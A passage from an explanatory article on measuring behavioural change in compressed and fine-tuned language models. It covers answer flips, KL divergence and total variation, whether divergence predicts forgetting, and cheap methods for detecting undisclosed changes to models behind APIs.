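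Gains and losses balance so well, even though a random change has more ways to spoil a right answer than to correct a wrong one, because models choose their wrong answers by smaller margins. In Llama2-70b, the best option led the second-best by an average of 0.76 in probability when the model was right, but by only 0.43 when it was wrong. The 4-bit version changed 5.0 per cent of the right answers and 13.2 per cent of the wrong ones. About half of the changed wrong answers became correct, more than the one in three expected by chance.

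Flips were more common when the model had to work through a problem in writing. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, an 8-bit copy of Cohere's R+ model matched the original's 69.5 per cent accuracy, but 12.4 per cent of its answers flipped.

Dutta and colleagues also argue that models with more flips write worse answers. They had GPT-4 grade answers to 80 two-part questions on a scale of ten, and the 4-bit Llama2-70b scored 7.02 against the original's 7.43. This evidence is rather weak, because the GPTQ 8-bit copy also dropped, to 7.23, with only 0.26 per cent flips on MMLU, which suggests that much of the difference could be noise in the grading. The 4-bit Llama2-13b even scored higher than its original. The researchers' own reading of the answers is more persuasive, though they acknowledge that it is subjective. In one example, a compressed copy confidently gave a physical explanation for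 why a satellite's orbit would shrink, when the original had said it would grow.

Flips are a sign that behaviour has changed, but they don't measure harm, so it helps to count the two directions separately. If 60 of 1,000 answers go from right to wrong and 40 go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 2 points, with a standard error of √100 / 1,000, or 1 point. If the developer had kept only each model's total number of right answers, and accuracy was around 60 per cent, the standard error would be 2.2 points, too large to distinguish the drop from noise.

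### From divergence to changed tokens

Across the compressed models, KL divergence and flips on MMLU had a rank correlation of 0.981. The two measures are therefore nearly interchangeable for ranking these models, but a developer can't infer from the correlation how many answers a divergence of, say, 0.01 nats has changed.

Felicio looked for a formula, using 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models. Both models in each pair read the same text, and Felicio counted the positions where the most probable token changed. These are not flips in Dutta and colleagues' sense, because a changed token may or may not alter an answer. For small and moderate changes,

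share of top tokens changed ≈ κ × √KL

where κ is a constant for one model and one collection of text. The square root appears because a small disturbance of size ε moves the gap between the top two tokens in proportion to ε, while KL divergence grows with ε². Quadrupling the divergence therefore only doubles the number of changed tokens. Nine very different kinds of disturbance, including quantization, pruning and random noise, followed almost the same curve.

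The constant varied from 0.13 to 0.57 across combinations of model and text, so a divergence of 0.01 nats could mean that anywhere from 1.3 to 5.7 per cent of top tokens had changed. Most of the variation comes from averaging the divergence over positions. Suppose every position in one text has a divergence of 0.01, while in another text one position in 25 has a divergence of 0.25 and the rest have none. Both texts average 0.01, but the average of the square roots is 0.1 in the first and 0.02 in the second. Worked mathematics is closer to the second text because most of its tokens are nearly certain, while ordinary prose is closer to the first.

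Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, avoids this problem. The share of changed top tokens was typically 1.05 times the total variation, and 95 per cent of the copies had a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29. A total variation of 0.03 therefore means roughly 3 per cent of the top tokens have changed. This holds only on average over many positions. In the tea example, the total variation is 0.3, but the top token doesn't change.

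Felicio then registered predictions for a new kind of text, Python programs, before testing eight of the models on it. The square-root shape held for all eight, and the ratio to total variation stayed between 0.98 and 1.05. But the predicted constant κ was off by more than 15 per cent in five of the models, and the different kinds of compression no longer shared one curve in any of the eight. In a second test on three new models, the ratio to total variation dropped to about 0.91 for one model on code.

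This matters less for a damage check. When two copies of one model were compared on one text, KL divergence misranked only 0.2 per cent of pairs. Across different models and texts, it misranked 10.8 per cent, against 1.3 per cent for total variation. A developer can safely use KL divergence to compare candidates on a fixed probe text but shouldn't adopt a limit from someone else's paper.

Felicio did not test fine-tuning, which may shift predictions in a particular direction rather than randomly. The number of changed tokens is also a poor guide to the effect on accuracy. Two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B had the same divergence on GSM8K, 0.10 nats, and nearly the same share of changed tokens, but one lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8.

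### Whether KL divergence predicts forgetting

Kalajdzievski had already defined forgetting using a measure closely related to KL divergence. A more ambitious claim is that divergence on the *new* task predicts how much a model forgets about everything else. If that were true, a developer could estimate forgetting without any old data.

The claim comes from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025). The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning on example answers. When both methods had taught the new skill equally well, the models trained with reinforcement learning did much better on six unrelated benchmarks. To find out why, the researchers designed a smaller experiment that they could run hundreds of times. They taught a small network to recognize digits and items of clothing,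 then trained it further to distinguish odd digits from even ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit, so the network could solve the task in many ways. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting about clothing each measure explained.

| Measure | Variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, earlier model first | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, updated model first | 0.93 |
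| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Size of weight changes | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Changes in internal activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |

They also tested the idea by working out which correct labels would require the smallest divergence and training the network on those. The network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning, which is much better evidence than a correlation. Their explanation is that reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, so it tends to find a solution near where it started.

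R² was 0.96 for the image task and 0.71 for the language models, which is still a strong relationship. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) similarly reports that safety and helpfulness scores fell as fine-tuned models diverged further from their base.

Later studies found a weaker link, or none. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on each of three tasks (instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic), using three methods for each task. They estimated divergence on 100 examples from the evaluation set. Across all 18 results, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52 (R² = 0.27).

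Much of that weakness comes from pooling the three tasks. Divergences reached 1,255 after arithmetic training but never passed 49 after general-knowledge training. Reinforcement learning on arithmetic gave Qwen-2.5-1.5B a divergence of 34.9 and 0.9 points of forgetting, while supervised training on general knowledge led to a divergence of only 3.0 and 14 points of forgetting. Within each task, the correlation recalculated from the published figures is 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for both arithmetic and general knowledge.

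Even those correlations mostly reflect the difference between reinforcement learning, which was low on both measures, and supervised training. One of the two supervised methods used a larger model's answers, and the other used the model's own. The method with the larger divergence caused more forgetting in only two of the six comparisons, so a developer using divergence to choose between two supervised runs would have done no better than chance.

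Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) found the most contrary results in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*. Their method trains a model to predict a sentence as if it had already read the start of the document, and they compared it with several kinds of fine-tuning. They measured divergence on the training documents, and forgetting on instruction following and mathematics.

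| Model | Training documents | Correlation: instruction following | Correlation: mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | Invented news | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | Biomedical | −0.54 | 0.39 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | Invented news | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

A negative correlation means that models with a larger divergence forgot less. Each of the eight correlations is calculated from six points and would have to reach about 0.81 to be statistically significant. None does, so the table neither confirms nor refutes the original claim. The biomedical documents also caused less forgetting overall, which left less to predict.

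The same paper includes a more direct test, which adds a divergence penalty to ordinary fine-tuning. On the news documents, the penalty raised Qwen-2.5-3B's instruction-following score from 64.4 to 70.0, close to the original 72.7. But it lowered Llama's score from 68.1 to 64.9, further below the original 85.3. Marek and colleagues nearly eliminated forgetting by applying their penalty to replayed general text. Holding predictions steady on old material may work better than holding them steady on the material the model is supposed to learn.

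Even on old tasks, greater divergence may not mean more forgetting. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained with reinforcement learning had diverged further on old tasks than a supervised one but forgotten less. This finding comes from a single comparison with one 3-billion-parameter model, and the reinforcement learning started from the supervised model instead of the original.

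The studies are easier to reconcile if divergence measures how much a model's predictions have changed on one kind of text. Shenfeld and colleagues compared gentle and drastic ways of learning the same task, where divergence varies a lot and probably matters most. It varies less between similar supervised runs, so what the model learned from its data can matter more. Training on documents complicates the comparison further, because a model can't learn new facts without changing its predictions about them. Divergence on the new task is therefore a reasonable way to spot an unusually drastic run among several with the same base model and data, but it doesn't replace testing old abilities.

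### Choosing what to measure

| Measurement | Cost | Access needed | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | One pass over the text, with almost nothing to store | Probability of each token in a chosen text | Collapse and broad forgetting | Gains that offset losses; changes among the wrong tokens |
| KL divergence | The same pass, plus stored probabilities or a second model in memory | Most of the probabilities from both models | Any shift in predictions on that text | Whether the shift is harmful; changes on other text |
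| Flips | Both models' answers to a fixed set of questions | Answers only | Changes that a steady score hides | Shifts too small to alter an answer; abilities the questions don't use |
| Small targeted tests | Writing and marking questions, and usually generating answers | Answers only | Loss of a particular skill or safeguard | Anything that nobody thought to test |

For a compressed model, all four should show almost no change, so the developer can set a limit on each. After fine-tuning, where the predictions have changed matters more than how much. The insurer from the earlier example should expect a large divergence on claims letters. A large divergence on program code would be surprising, even if perplexity on code had stayed level, and would justify testing the model on a few coding problems.

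Like perplexity, KL divergence depends on the probe text, so it can also miss a loss of refusals if the text contains no dangerous requests. Even a developer with little time should ask the model 50 or 100 questions that test the behaviors whose failure would do the most harm.

### Models that users can't inspect

A company may change the model behind its interface without telling the people who use it. Users can still count flips and run targeted tests, but repeating those every hour is expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, describe a much cheaper alarm for services that return log probabilities:

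1. Send the single letter "x" ten times, asking for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities of the most likely candidates.
2. Do the same again later.
3. Average each candidate's log probability within each batch, and then average the absolute differences between the batches.
4. Shuffle the 20 replies between the two batches many times, repeating step 3 each time. If the real difference is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the model has probably changed.

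The shuffling is necessary because the figures fluctuate even when the model stays the same, partly because the provider processes many users' requests together.

In a test on 290 altered copies of five open models, the method gave the altered model a higher score than the unaltered one 91.5 per cent of the time. The figure for asking 100 algebra questions from MMLU was 87.8 per cent, but the margins of error overlap, so the method may not be more accurate. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with the single-letter method and $332 with the algebra questions. The method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, though every method had difficulty detecting LoRA fine-tuning.

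The check is so sensitive that a single step of fine-tuning, which is unlikely to harm anyone, can set off an alarm. New hardware or software at the provider can also set it off. The check also needs log probabilities, and only 23 per cent of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) offers a method that needs only the output tokens. It searches for prompts on which a tiny change in the model greatly alters how often each token comes out, then keeps sending those prompts and compares the results. An alarm from either method shows only that something has changed. To find out whether the change matters, the user has to rerun a few questions with known answers.
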